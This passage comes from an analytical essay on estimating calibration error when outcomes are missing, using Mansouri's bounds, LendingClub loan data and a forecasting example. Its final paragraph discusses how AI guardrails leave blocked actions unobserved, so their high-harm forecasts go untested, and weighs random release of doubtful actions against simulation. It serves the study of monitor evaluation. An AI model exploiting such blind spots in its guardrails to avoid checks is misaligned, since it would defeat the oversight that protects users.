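The comparison understates what random recovery can do because it counts only the recovered outcomes and keeps the original limits on all the others. A random sample is also evidence about the outcomes that remain hidden. Here, 16% of the hidden outcomes is about 4,700 loans, enough to estimate the default rate among all the hidden loans to within a little over one percentage point. Mansouri acknowledges that known randomisation can identify more. A random sample could also show how large Γ needs to be,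 so an analyst with a limited budget might do best to spend part of it on a random sample.

The same reasoning applies to the mixed pool in the running example, where half the questions at each forecast had resolved and the ECE was at most 0.382 without assumptions. If the recovered answers have the same frequencies as the resolved ones, recovering all the missing answers at forecast 0.9 lowers the upper bound to 0.295, while recovering the same number at forecast 0.5 lowers it only to 0.332.

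Mansouri's bounds require overlap, meaning that every kind of case must have some chance of having its outcome observed. Mansouri also analysed 390,644 LendingClub applications from 2012 to see how the bounds would change the assessment of real applicants. Nearly half of them, 180,903, had a recorded credit score below 660, the platform's minimum, and none of these led to a loan. With no observed default rate for such applicants, Mansouri extended a model fitted on the issued loans to cover them. The resulting ranges depend on that extrapolation, and Mansouri's theorem doesn't cover them. Century-ahead questions also have no observed outcomes, so bounds on their calibration error would depend on extrapolation and fall outside the theorem too.

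The missing answers must also be recoverable. Questions about past events that somebody could still investigate meet this condition, such as whether an attacker exploited a known flaw or whether approved code contains a hidden error. Questions about the next century or the result of an action that nobody took do not. Mansouri notes that learning whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid requires a causal model or an experiment, since no repayment record exists.

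A guardrail causes this last problem itself, because its developers see what happens after the actions it allows but not what would have happened after those it blocks. Its resolved questions are therefore mostly ones with low forecasts of harm, and there is no evidence about whether its high forecasts are right. The lottery under minimax regret would provide some evidence, because it allows a random share of the doubtful actions. But if their risk could be as high as 0.03, every 1,000 actions allowed this way could cause about 30 harms, which is acceptable only if each harm is minor. Developers could instead run the blocked actions in a simulated environment, but to apply the results to the real world, they would again have to assume a limit on how far the two differ.
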